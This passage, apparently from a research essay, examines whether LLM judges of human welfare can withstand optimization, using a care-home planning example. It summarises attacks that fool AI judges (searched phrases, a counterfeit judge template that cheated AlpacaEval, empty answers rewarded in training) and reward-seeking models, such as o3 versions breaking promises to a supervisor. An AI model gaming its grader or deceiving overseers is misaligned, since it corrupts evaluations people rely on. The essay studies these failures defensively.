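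Raina and colleagues ran the search on a small open model with three billion parameters, then attached the phrases it found to texts scored by other models, including ChatGPT. The phrases worked on those models too, and in some cases the other judges gave the maximum score regardless of the text. Somebody bidding to run a care home could therefore prepare an attack without access to the city's judge. By contrast, the attacks on large reward models described earlier transferred weakly or not at all. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to influence than judges that scored one. They also had some success detecting the phrases by measuring how improbable a language model finds the text.

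Later in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model" in three popular chatbot tests judged by GPT-4 (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). A null model is a program that returns the same fixed text to every request instead of answering it. One of the tests, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 requests, and the judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer to the same request.

The researchers first tried persuasion, but fixed texts that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them won less than 1% of the time. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so that the judge mistook a fake pair of answers for the real one. This text won 76.8% of comparisons, after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. Adding an opening string found by random search raised the figure to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. The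 same method scored 83.0 on the second test, where the best real model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on the third, where the best scored 8.96. The researchers tuned the opening string on a public set of requests and never used the ones in the tests.

A tester who had tried only flattery and blunt orders would have called this judge robust, but its resistance to those obvious attempts was a poor guide to what a search would find. That lesson is likely to last longer than the specific results, because developers could probably block the counterfeit form by cleaning up submissions before the judge reads them, and both studies used judges that are now old.

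### A training run that collapsed into empty answers

A model can also learn to fool a judge during training, without anyone designing an attack. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer reasoning questions. A judge with 72 billion parameters compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no, and the model earned a reward for each yes. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opening phrase that announced a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

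The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and opening phrases in several languages. The table shows the percentage of these responses that each judge wrongly accepted on a set of general questions.

| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.4% | 70.5% |
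| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low rates for o1 and Claude are encouraging, but whether they are low enough depends on how hard the questions are. If a judge accepts 60% of a model's honest answers and 4% of its empty ones, training will favour honest answers. But if the questions are so hard that only 1% of honest answers succeed, empty answers will be rewarded more often. On a second set of questions, o1 accepted one of the opening phrases 10.8% of the time.

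Zhao and colleagues report that two natural defences, asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, but a welfare judge could hardly assess a plan without knowing which town or care home it is for.

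Retraining worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, none of which had appeared in the new examples. The smaller judge also still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. However, the empty responses came from a fixed list of ten, and searching for new responses that fool the retrained judges would be a harder test.

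The empty answers contain no false statements or instructions, but they influence the judge without giving it relevant information, so they belong in the same category as text that addresses the judge. They are worrying for welfare judges because they influenced this judge even though it had a correct answer to compare them with, and a judge of possible futures never has one.

### Responses that one judge flags and people reject

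The next study comes from research on jailbreaks, where judges decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. A high score counts as a success for the attacker, so the error that corresponds to an overrated care-home plan is a false alarm, in which the judge calls a harmless response harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five attack methods to collect responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests. One method, a form of best-of-n, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Another uses a judge's verdicts to revise the attack. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful.

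Four automated judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, at classifying 2,746 responses, half of them labeled harmful. One judge's accuracy on responses to unaltered requests was 45% for one chatbot and 58% for another. Adjusting the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have fixed the low accuracy. For one judge and one chatbot, a randomly chosen harmful response received a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

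To save labour, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so these figures do not mean that the judges guess on ordinary responses. The sample is still informative about search, because a planner that keeps the highest-scoring plans also discards the easy cases. The result suggests that a second judge may be a poor check on the first judge's selections. Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings.

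The researchers also found that as the attacks went on, human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, the judges' scores did not consistently rise, and the responses became no easier to judge. This differs from the usual overoptimization curve, where the score keeps climbing while the true value falls. Part of the reason is that only flagged responses were labelled, so harm was already fairly high at the start. The researchers also think these attacks mainly stop a chatbot from refusing and do little to make its answers more harmful once it complies. The flat harm ratings are therefore weak evidence that the attacks were exploiting the judge.

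The evidence about repeated sampling is better. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms across 10,000 responses even if the chatbot never complies, and the usual method of counting would record a successful attack. In one comparison, the best-of-n attack, which samples many responses, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

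In this case the judges were wrong about what the responses contained, so it is closest to deception about the facts, though nobody wrote the responses to deceive. A judge assessing plans for a care home would make the same kind of error if it mistook a plan that only mentions residents' freedom for one that provides it.

### Training agents on a judge's moral scores

Training models on a judge's score can improve their behavior. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained agents partly on such scores and found that they behaved better on a separate test. The agents were open language models with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One group's reward was its game payoff plus a score from Claude Sonnet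 4.6 for the quality of its moral reasoning. Another group received a simpler bonus for moral actions instead of the judge's score.

The test had 30 short stories, each with four possible choices. In one, a poor family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits to be served. Annotators had rated every choice for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and fairness, and these ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical. Singh then repeated the test with persona attacks, instructions to take on a role that conflicts with the agent's morals. The five roles included a hard-headed realist, an eminent expert who has disproved ethics, and a scheming character from a television series.

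In the largest model, the attacks worsened the average score by 0.162 without moral training and by 0.031 after training on the judge's scores. The simpler bonus worked about as well, at 0.032. Another experiment used 205 stories and five repetitions, and also exposed the agents to some personas during training. The average damage fell from 0.175 to 0.030 with the judge's scores but only to 0.168 when random numbers replaced them, so the content of the scores mattered.

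Singh gives several cautions. The absolute change summarizes the improvement better than the factor of 5.2, which is unstable because it divides one small number by another. A single research group rated the choices without measuring how much its members agreed, and nobody checked the judge against human moral judgments. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no clear effect with 30 stories. The largest model also got worse at ordinary moral questions, with accuracy on part of the ETHICS dataset falling from 78.0% to 66.5%.

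Fictional framing remained effective after training. With the television character as its persona, the trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.125, about four times its score without an attack but still better than the untrained model's 0.265. The 9-billion-parameter model was no better after training on the judge's scores (0.288, against 0.246 before). In the larger experiment, an unnamed fictional role had almost no effect on the trained agents, but two famous characters that had not appeared in training still made them considerably worse.

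These attacks targeted agents choosing what to do, so they don't show that a judge would overrate a plan told as a story. But they give testers a reason to test this, because a judge reading a plan narrated by a charming and ruthless mayor might adopt the mayor's way of thinking.

The training was also fairly mild, stopping after 95 episodes in the larger experiment. Singh does not claim that the agents avoided exploiting the judge's weaknesses. They may have learned to write at length, hedge, and name ethical theories because the judge rewards these things, or to sound more moral than they act. They may also have moved towards the judge's moral opinions where these differ from people's. That would be a case of exploiting a judge's view of what is good, and researchers could not detect it with an unvalidated judge.

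### Inputs optimized for a model's own valuations

None of the experiments so far searched directly for scenarios that a model wrongly considers good. The closest attempt, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) by Richard Ren and colleagues, studied what models prefer for themselves. The researchers showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They fitted utilities to the answers using the method Mazeika and colleagues had applied to outcomes in the world. They then optimized new inputs to win these comparisons and called them "euphorics".

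For text, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a writer to produce descriptions that a model would prefer to others. One description, produced for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, lists small pleasures, including sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, children's laughter and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety also reports in its newsletter that models preferred mundane scenes, such as a cosy afternoon, to curing cancer, and it warns that blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that people want.

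This scene differs from the molecular smileys of older thought experiments because nothing in it is strange, and most people would enjoy such an afternoon. They would object to how highly it was ranked, which a reader could not tell from the text alone. If a welfare judge had the same fault, a plan that dwells on the smell of the bakery could outscore one that reopens the dialysis unit. Comparing the highest-scoring plan with something that plainly matters more would expose the error, but checking whether the plan sounds pleasant would not.

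The researchers also optimized images, adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the model's preference. The resulting images look like coloured noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiling families or gardens. According to a walkthrough of the paper, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), these images ranked above 97% to 100% of 644 written descriptions, including one of the end of world hunger. The walkthrough also reports that an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another. The images resemble the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found for reward models. They are less relevant to welfare judges than the readable text because a judge of written plans would never be given images.

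The researchers optimized only for the choice between two inputs, but models exposed to the images also rated their own happiness higher and wrote more cheerfully. Ren told *Fortune* that this suggests wellbeing is a robust construct (Gioino, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, 2026). But if a search can raise several of a model's answers together, anyone testing a judge can't treat agreement among those answers as an independent check on any one of them.

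The study is only a partial precedent for judging human welfare, mainly because it asked models about their own happiness rather than about what is good for people. A model that rates a sunny afternoon above a cure for cancer for its own happiness might well rank the two correctly by their benefit to people. There is also no obvious standard for checking the models' answers. A panel of nurses can find out whether a care-home plan would be good for the residents, but it is unclear what would make a model's report of its own preferences wrong.

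It is also uncertain what the models' answers measure. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that existing experiments, including those of Ren and colleagues, do not adequately separate something like pleasure from preferences, judgments of value or role-play. The bioethicist Jeff Sebo suggests similarly in Gioino's article that a model may be expressing what a helpful assistant would feel in the situation. Whether the results matter for welfare judges depends on which explanation is right. If the models were judging value, the search found real faults in how they judge what is good, which might carry over to judgments about people. If they were playing a character, the search found the text that best suits a contented assistant, which has much less bearing on how the models would rank plans for a town.

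## How much robustness does a welfare judge need?

Searches have found texts that both reward models and prompted judges badly overrate. A city may still be able to use such a judge to rank care-home plans, because the judge only has to withstand the search the city will run. That search could be a choice among four drafts, or optimization by a capable planner whose only aim is a high score.

### Two children and a grader

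Alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker would rather not depend on a robust judge. In 2022 they criticized designs in which an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor's main or only aim is a high grade. They argued that such an actor looks for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader was meant to measure.

They illustrate the problem with the example of a mother who can choose what her misbehaving son cares about at school. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the boy study, and she is happy with either. Then evaluation-child gets to know her better. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so without realizing it she rates plans a little higher if they keep her son near the gym. He starts spending time there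 instead of on schoolwork. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that drawing a strange set of scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees earns a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because they don't get any work done.

Evaluation-child consults his own idea of how the mother would rate each plan, so she doesn't have to be present. The argument therefore also covers a planner that has learned a welfare judge's standards and never tampers with the judge.

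Turner and Baker are fairly sure that no grader can withstand a superintelligent actor of this kind. They think a grader for making diamonds, petting dogs or moving a single strawberry would fail too, which suggests to them that the problem is the design, not the complexity of human values. If so, teaching a judge more about welfare won't fix it. They also don't expect much from improving the grader alongside the actor. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but perhaps not when the writer knows how the checker works and exploits its weak points.

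They give no proof of this, but past attacks support it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. The essay estimates a 35% chance that nobody ever solves this kind of vulnerability.

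Turner and Baker accept some uses of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun still wants the fun rather than a high rating. They also accept using a grader during training to teach a system to care about diamonds. But they reject exhaustive search over all possible plans, because it finds the grader's largest errors even if no part of the system aims for a high grade. Picking the best of four care-home plans is far from exhaustive search, but picking the best of 10,000 is closer to it.

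### Planners that search against their own values

Value-child also has to choose between plans, presumably by estimating how much work each will get done. If he considers enough plans, his own estimate for one of them may be far too high.

In an online discussion of whether safe AI has to withstand an adversary, one participant argued that the adversary is the agent's own planning. In a typical design, one network predicts what will happen, another suggests actions, a third estimates how good the results are, and a tree search picks the action with the highest estimate. Together, these parts search for situations that the third network overrates, even though none of them is malicious.

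Another participant replied that capable agents don't have to plan like this. People build on methods that have worked before and avoid ones likely to mislead them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible. An agent that has learned to make diamonds would have good reason to study geology but little reason to look for "Liemonds", fakes that fit its own idea of a diamond, because nothing in its training rewarded that search.

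The first participant answered that a new environment may offer new kinds of fake diamonds that are easier to make than real ones. The agent wouldn't regard making them as cheating, since by its own standards they would be diamonds. The second accepted that an agent could use its planning to make such fakes, but saw no reason to assume that it would.

This dispute matters most for planners that do their own reasoning. With best-of-n, the city has already settled it by building a search that always picks the highest-scoring option.

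### Grade-seeking that nobody designed

Developers may also get evaluation-child without choosing to. Turner has argued that they usually shouldn't expect this, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. For example, a robot rewarded for picking up litter may come to care about litter and never think about reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for the opposite outcome in OpenAI's o3. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task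 while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In similar tests on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also increasingly followed the grader during training, while its response to other authorities changed little. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that the public used.

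In the promise test, the models followed what they took to be the grader's wishes, which is very different from hunting for scribbles on a blackboard. But it is the disposition that Turner and Baker warn about, and it is hard to spot. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Similarly, a planner might leave sedatives out of a care-home plan only because it expects the judge to penalize them. It would pass every test run with that judge, but might put the sedatives back for a judge that doesn't check medication.

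Meinke thinks today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The replication was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

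One explanation for the difference could be how varied the training was. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because such a goal gets reinforced in more circumstances. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, where an AI can earn reward in each training environment either by thinking about what the grader wants or by using a skill specific to that environment.

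Suppose an AI gets 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly across environments that each need a different skill. With 10 environments it can practise each skill 100 times, but with 500 it can practise each only twice. Reward-seeking, or thinking about the grader, can help in every environment, so all 1,000 attempts may reinforce it either way. With enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate in this theoretical model even if it starts out rare. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. As a commenter pointed out, it also ignores the drawbacks of the extra reasoning.

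Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training. Such measurements could help test arguments such as the one that varied training favours reward-seeking. Training a planner on a welfare judge's scores for towns, schools and care homes together should teach it more about welfare than training on care homes alone. But if varied training does favour reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, it may also teach the planner to work out what the judge will score highly.

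Traits can spread even if nobody rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe changes in gene frequency. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany success. Suppose half of a planner's drafts mention a garden, and these drafts average 6 points while the others average 4. If training makes drafts more common in proportion to their scores, the share with gardens rises from 50% to 60%, even if the extra points came entirely from better staffing.

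### Correcting the judge as the planner changes

In a discussion of FAR AI's essay, one commenter argued that a reward model doesn't need to be right about every possible text. It only needs to be mostly right about the texts that the current policy writes, provided that people keep correcting it. The process would go like this:

1. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates.
2. Some of these answers appear in the samples that developers show to people, who mark them down.
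3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new verdicts.
4. The policy trains against the new version, which has other faults that the policy has not found yet.

Each round of verdicts makes it safe to optimize a little further. Developers deploy the policy, not the reward model, so faults in the reward model do no harm if the policy never reaches them. The commenter added that training on human feedback already works well commercially and that larger models seem to need less of it.

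A recent experiment at Anthropic also suggests that a judge can be good enough for a particular training run without being robust in general. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much larger model. However, the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, whereas nobody knows the right answer for a plan to redesign a town.

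The other main participant in the FAR AI discussion agreed that enough rounds of correction could work, but doubted that people could supply them fast enough. The number needed depends largely on how well each correction generalizes. If marking down one plan that puts sedatives in the evening meal teaches the judge to object to all secret medication, a few corrections will be enough. If the judge has to learn each combination of 20 drugs, 10 ways of giving them and 5 excuses separately, it needs 1,000. The participant also noted that adversarial training had left models vulnerable to new attacks, and expected the need for corrections to grow once developers wanted systems to do things no human can do.

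The sceptic also worried about what the policy learns in the meantime. If developers reward bad behaviour for a while and then penalize it, the penalty might remove the behaviour or teach the system to hide it. The first commenter expected these failures to be mostly harmless, because they would show up early as poor work that companies have a strong incentive to fix.

To avoid rewarding bad behaviour at all, the sceptic suggested that developers train the policy for a while, collect human verdicts on its answers and retrain the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the stage with the better reward model, moving on only once people approved of the result. This would be slow, but the delay would measure how much the judge's lack of robustness slows training.

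The first commenter was assuming low stakes, where no single output does irreparable damage. This is a reasonable assumption for a city that redraws its bus timetable every spring, because it can correct the timetable when passengers report that they can no longer get to hospital. But if the city planned to demolish the hospital, it could discover the mistake too late to reverse it.

### Settling for good enough

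A city can also use a less robust judge if it searches less hard for high-scoring plans. One approach is satisficing, or accepting any plan that scores above a threshold. The rule doesn't specify which of these plans to choose, so a planner that always picks the highest-scoring one still follows it. Capping the score has a similar weakness. Turner and Baker point out that if good plans can reach the maximum, many bad ones probably can too.

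The threshold also has to be moderate, as the care-home example showed. One draft in 10,000 had a hidden flaw that made it score about 8 although it was worth −2. Suppose the city accepts the first draft that scores above 7. Sound drafts almost never score that high, so the planner writes about 12,000 drafts on average before submitting one, and that one is flawed more than 99% of the time.

A quantilizer, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, uses a fixed share of drafts instead of a fixed score. It ranks a planner's ordinary drafts by score and picks one at random from a top share, such as the top 1%. In the care-home example, the results depend on the share as follows.

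| Share of drafts kept | Chance of picking a flawed draft | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 96% | −1.8 |

Keeping the top 1% of drafts makes any particular draft at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as before, so a flaw found in one draft in 10,000 can turn up in at most one choice in 100. This limit holds however highly the judge scores the flawed draft and however many drafts the planner writes. Choosing the best of 100 drafts has the same limit, so a city that keeps the number of drafts small gets much of the protection of a quantilizer.

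The guarantee weakens as flawed plans become more common among the ordinary drafts. If one draft in 100 were flawed, the top 1% would consist almost entirely of flawed ones. Flaws could be that common if developers had already trained the planner on the judge's scores. Turner and Baker ask where a safe starting distribution would come from, and doubt that random sequences of actions would provide one. Even if each decision has only a 1% chance of producing a flawed plan, the chance of at least one flawed plan in 100 decisions is 63%, and a 1% chance is already too high if the flaw could kill people.

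Drafts from a language model are a more promising start, because they mostly resemble things that people might write. In another online discussion, an alignment researcher suggested that this is why language models rarely produce edge instantiations. A second participant gave counterexamples from the game Minecraft, in which a Claude model took wood from somebody's house when asked to collect some, and kept building walls around a player it was asked to protect, which also stopped the player from moving. The first participant conceded that models acting as agents might be different, although the model may also have taken the wood because it failed to see what it belonged to.

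### What it costs to stay close to typical plans

Developers can also rely on the Kullback–Leibler penalty to restrain the search, though it heavily penalizes good but unusual plans. If a planner would ordinarily write a plan with probability p, choosing that plan every time produces a divergence of log(1/p). This is 2.3 nats for a plan found in one draft in ten and 13.8 nats for a plan found in one draft in a million.

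Suppose the rare plan puts a nursery school in the care home, so that residents can spend their mornings with children, and this would be wonderful for everyone. If the penalty is one point per unit of distance, this plan has to score 11.5 points more than the common one to be worth choosing. No sound draft in the care-home example could make up that difference. The penalty depends on how rare a plan is, so an equally rare plan with sedatives would get the same penalty. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a similar drawback, because it will choose the nursery school at most once in 10,000 attempts.

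Distance from the starting model is also an unreliable measure of danger. In an earlier example based on the results of Kwa and colleagues, training made certain replies ten million times as likely, yet the trained model's distance was only about 0.15. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a distance of 4.6 but makes no reply more than 100 times as likely. A developer who allowed a distance of up to 1 would approve the first system and reject the second, even though the second is much safer against rare flaws.

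### Knowing when to stop

JD Pressman suggested finding out how much optimization a judge can withstand and stopping before that point. Developers can't find that point from the judge's own scores, so they need reference verdicts for comparison. They will learn most by collecting these verdicts on the plans the judge scores highest.

In the care-home example, a panel that reads ten random drafts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the flaw. If it instead reads the winners of ten separate searches of 1,000 drafts each, the chance rises to about 63%, and with 10,000 drafts per search the panel is almost certain to see a flawed winner. Developers could therefore increase the search in stages, have the panel read several winners at each stage, and go back to an earlier stage if the winners get worse. This works only if the panel can recognize the flaw and developers adopt none of the plans until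 it has finished.

Between panels, the city can watch for warning signs that take less effort to check, such as disagreement with a second judge or an implausibly high score. If it investigates every care-home plan that scores above 6.5, it will catch about 93% of the flawed drafts, and the best of 10,000 sound drafts will set off a false alarm about 2% of the time. But if the flaw added 7 points instead of 10, flawed drafts would score around 5, which is normal for the best sound drafts in a large search. A planner with access to the threshold could also aim for scores just below it.

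### Errors that nobody has to maximize

Joe Carlsmith thinks much of the pessimism about imperfect values comes from imagining an AI that optimizes them without limit. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AIs will end up with strange motivations, pursue them with superhuman power and leave a world worthless to people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that long-term goals have to be exactly right if a superintelligence is going to optimize them extremely hard, but he denies that developers should build such a system. They could instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

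He expects these refusals to tolerate more error. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make. For example, an attacker can alter a picture of a gorilla until a classifier labels it a school bus. But classifiers are still reliable enough for many practical uses, even on kinds of pictures that were not in their training data. Similarly, an AI with somewhat alien motivations might behave safely in every situation it actually meets.

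When Carlsmith gave a talk on this argument in December 2025, an audience member objected that image classifiers do well because nothing is searching for their mistakes, whereas much of future AIs' ability might come from search. They added that even two people who agree about everyday matters might disagree completely about the best option in a huge set of strange ones.

Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a good reason to worry about generalization. He said that searching for the "maximally cat picture" might well produce something weird, but that ChatGPT just draws a cat if asked for one. As with the face generators discussed earlier, drawing a picture to fit a request is different from searching for the pixels that a cat detector rates highest. His ChatGPT example is therefore reassuring if a city asks a model to write a care-home plan, but it is little evidence of what would happen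 if the city ranked 10,000 plans by a model's score.

His main answer was that refusals don't have to involve maximizing anything. An honest person declines to lie without looking for the most honest possible statement, and may refuse to lie today even if this means telling five lies later. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty would refuse slightly different things, and that would probably be fine.

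For a welfare judge, this favours asking which plans would clearly harm people rather than which plan is best. However, Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals may search for a way around whatever it is forbidden to do, so the refusals have to cover enough of the nearby alternatives. The filter in Khattar and colleagues' robot experiment had the same weakness, passing more unsafe movements when it had more candidates to check.

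### What each use demands

FAR AI's essay rates alignment methods by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the model that checks it. It rates the risk as high when developers train on a learned reward model, and low to medium when they use the checking model only for audits, since audits don't directly reward the system for fooling them. These ratings are subjective estimates, but the same approach helps compare uses of a welfare judge. The table assumes that people can reverse a bad decision. Where they can't, each use needs a much lower rate of serious errors.

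| Use of the judge | Search against it | Robustness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a plan that people wrote | Almost none | Sound judgment on ordinary cases |
| Auditing a finished plan once | Little, unless the planner anticipates the audit | Few missed harms, including in well-presented plans |
| Filtering plans made for another purpose | Grows with the number of drafts, especially if the planner revises rejected ones until they pass | Few harmful plans passed among those the planner writes |
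| Picking the best of n drafts | Makes any draft at most n times as likely | Badly overrated drafts much rarer than one in n |
| Picking at random from the top 1% | Makes any draft at most 100 times as likely | Badly overrated drafts much rarer than one in 100 |
| Training a planner, with regular human correction | Heavy, but with pauses to fix errors | Accuracy on the planner's current drafts until the next correction |
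| Training a planner on a fixed judge | Heavy and uninterrupted | Accuracy on every kind of plan the planner may learn to write before training stops |
| Giving a capable planner the score as its only aim | Deliberate and adaptive | No serious error that the planner can find, which Turner and Baker consider unachievable |

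## Who decides that a judge is wrong about an extreme future?

A test of a welfare judge is only as good as the reference verdict it uses. Chat answers often have a good reference, because testers can run a program's tests or ask someone who has read a whole story whether an answer about it is right. Strange futures have no similar reference. Nobody has lived in a town where a drug in the water keeps everyone cheerful, so testers can't ask residents, and few people will closely read a forty-page plan for one. Even readers who agree on every fact about the town may disagree about whether life there is good, because they have different views of what makes a life go well.

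### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort these views into three families. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Preference theories hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

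The theories mostly agree about ordinary lives. A reopened clinic relieves pain, gives townspeople something they asked for and protects their health, so a judge that had learned any of the three theories would rate it highly. Ordinary cases therefore can't show which theory a judge follows.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that shows how these theories differ. Someone floats in a tank while the machine gives them the experience of writing a great novel and making friends. For a hedonist, this life is as good as a real one that feels the same. By most objective lists it is much worse, since the person has no friends and has written nothing. For a preference theorist, it depends on what the person wanted. If they wanted to actually write a novel, they have failed without knowing it, but if they understood the machine and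 chose it anyway, they got what they wanted.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an essay discussed below, treats the machine as simply an objection to hedonism and adds that connecting a baby to it would also seem very bad. A baby has no wishes about contact with the real world, so a preference theorist has less reason to object in this case, unless the wishes the child would otherwise have developed also count.

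The table compares some futures with ordinary life in the same place.

| Future | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care home hires more night staff | Better | Better | Better |
| Staff secretly drug residents into a dull calm | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Staff secretly give residents a drug that makes them blissful | Better | Worse for most | Probably worse |
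| Well-informed residents choose an experience machine | Better | Better | Probably worse |
| A child grows up in an experience machine | Better | Unclear | Probably worse |

The care-home plan deceives residents by putting sedatives in their evening meal, but it is a clear mistake only if the drug also dulls their pleasure. A consistent hedonist would have some trouble objecting if the drug made them blissful and had no side effects.

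### The dispute over blissful AIs

People are already arguing about a much larger version of this case. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus suffering across all beings that can feel. If AIs turn out to feel pleasure, and get more of it than humans do from the same energy, the largest total may come from giving them everything. The essay cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. It accepts that the people it criticizes may not want humans to die out, but warns that some might risk extinction for the chance of so much bliss. Connor Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) similarly criticizes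 effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, as too open to handing the future to AI.

In an online discussion of the AI Frontiers essay, one commenter objected that it treats impartiality as refuted because people dislike one of its conclusions, when slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The commenter added that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may feel nothing or may mostly suffer. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not pursue anybody's wellbeing, so even someone who hopes for a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first.

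AI Frontiers recommends an alternative theory, which Dan Hendrycks (2026) had proposed a few months earlier in *Eigenism*. It weights concern for others by how closely they are connected to oneself, so it allows parents to put their own children first. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* replies that, by the theory's own illustrative figures, each person should treat themselves as mattering about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. Each side rejects the other's theory because of an extreme verdict it finds absurd.

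The two sides disagree about whose lives count and how to add them up, even though they could agree completely about what makes a single life go well. A welfare judge needs instructions on this too. Otherwise, it might give a galaxy of blissful AIs a high score that correctly answers a question its users didn't mean to ask. People even disagree about whether human extinction would be bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* distinguishes those who think extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, those who also count the loss of everything that would have followed, and those who would welcome it.

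### What could serve as a reference

Testers can get reference verdicts from several places.

| Reference | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
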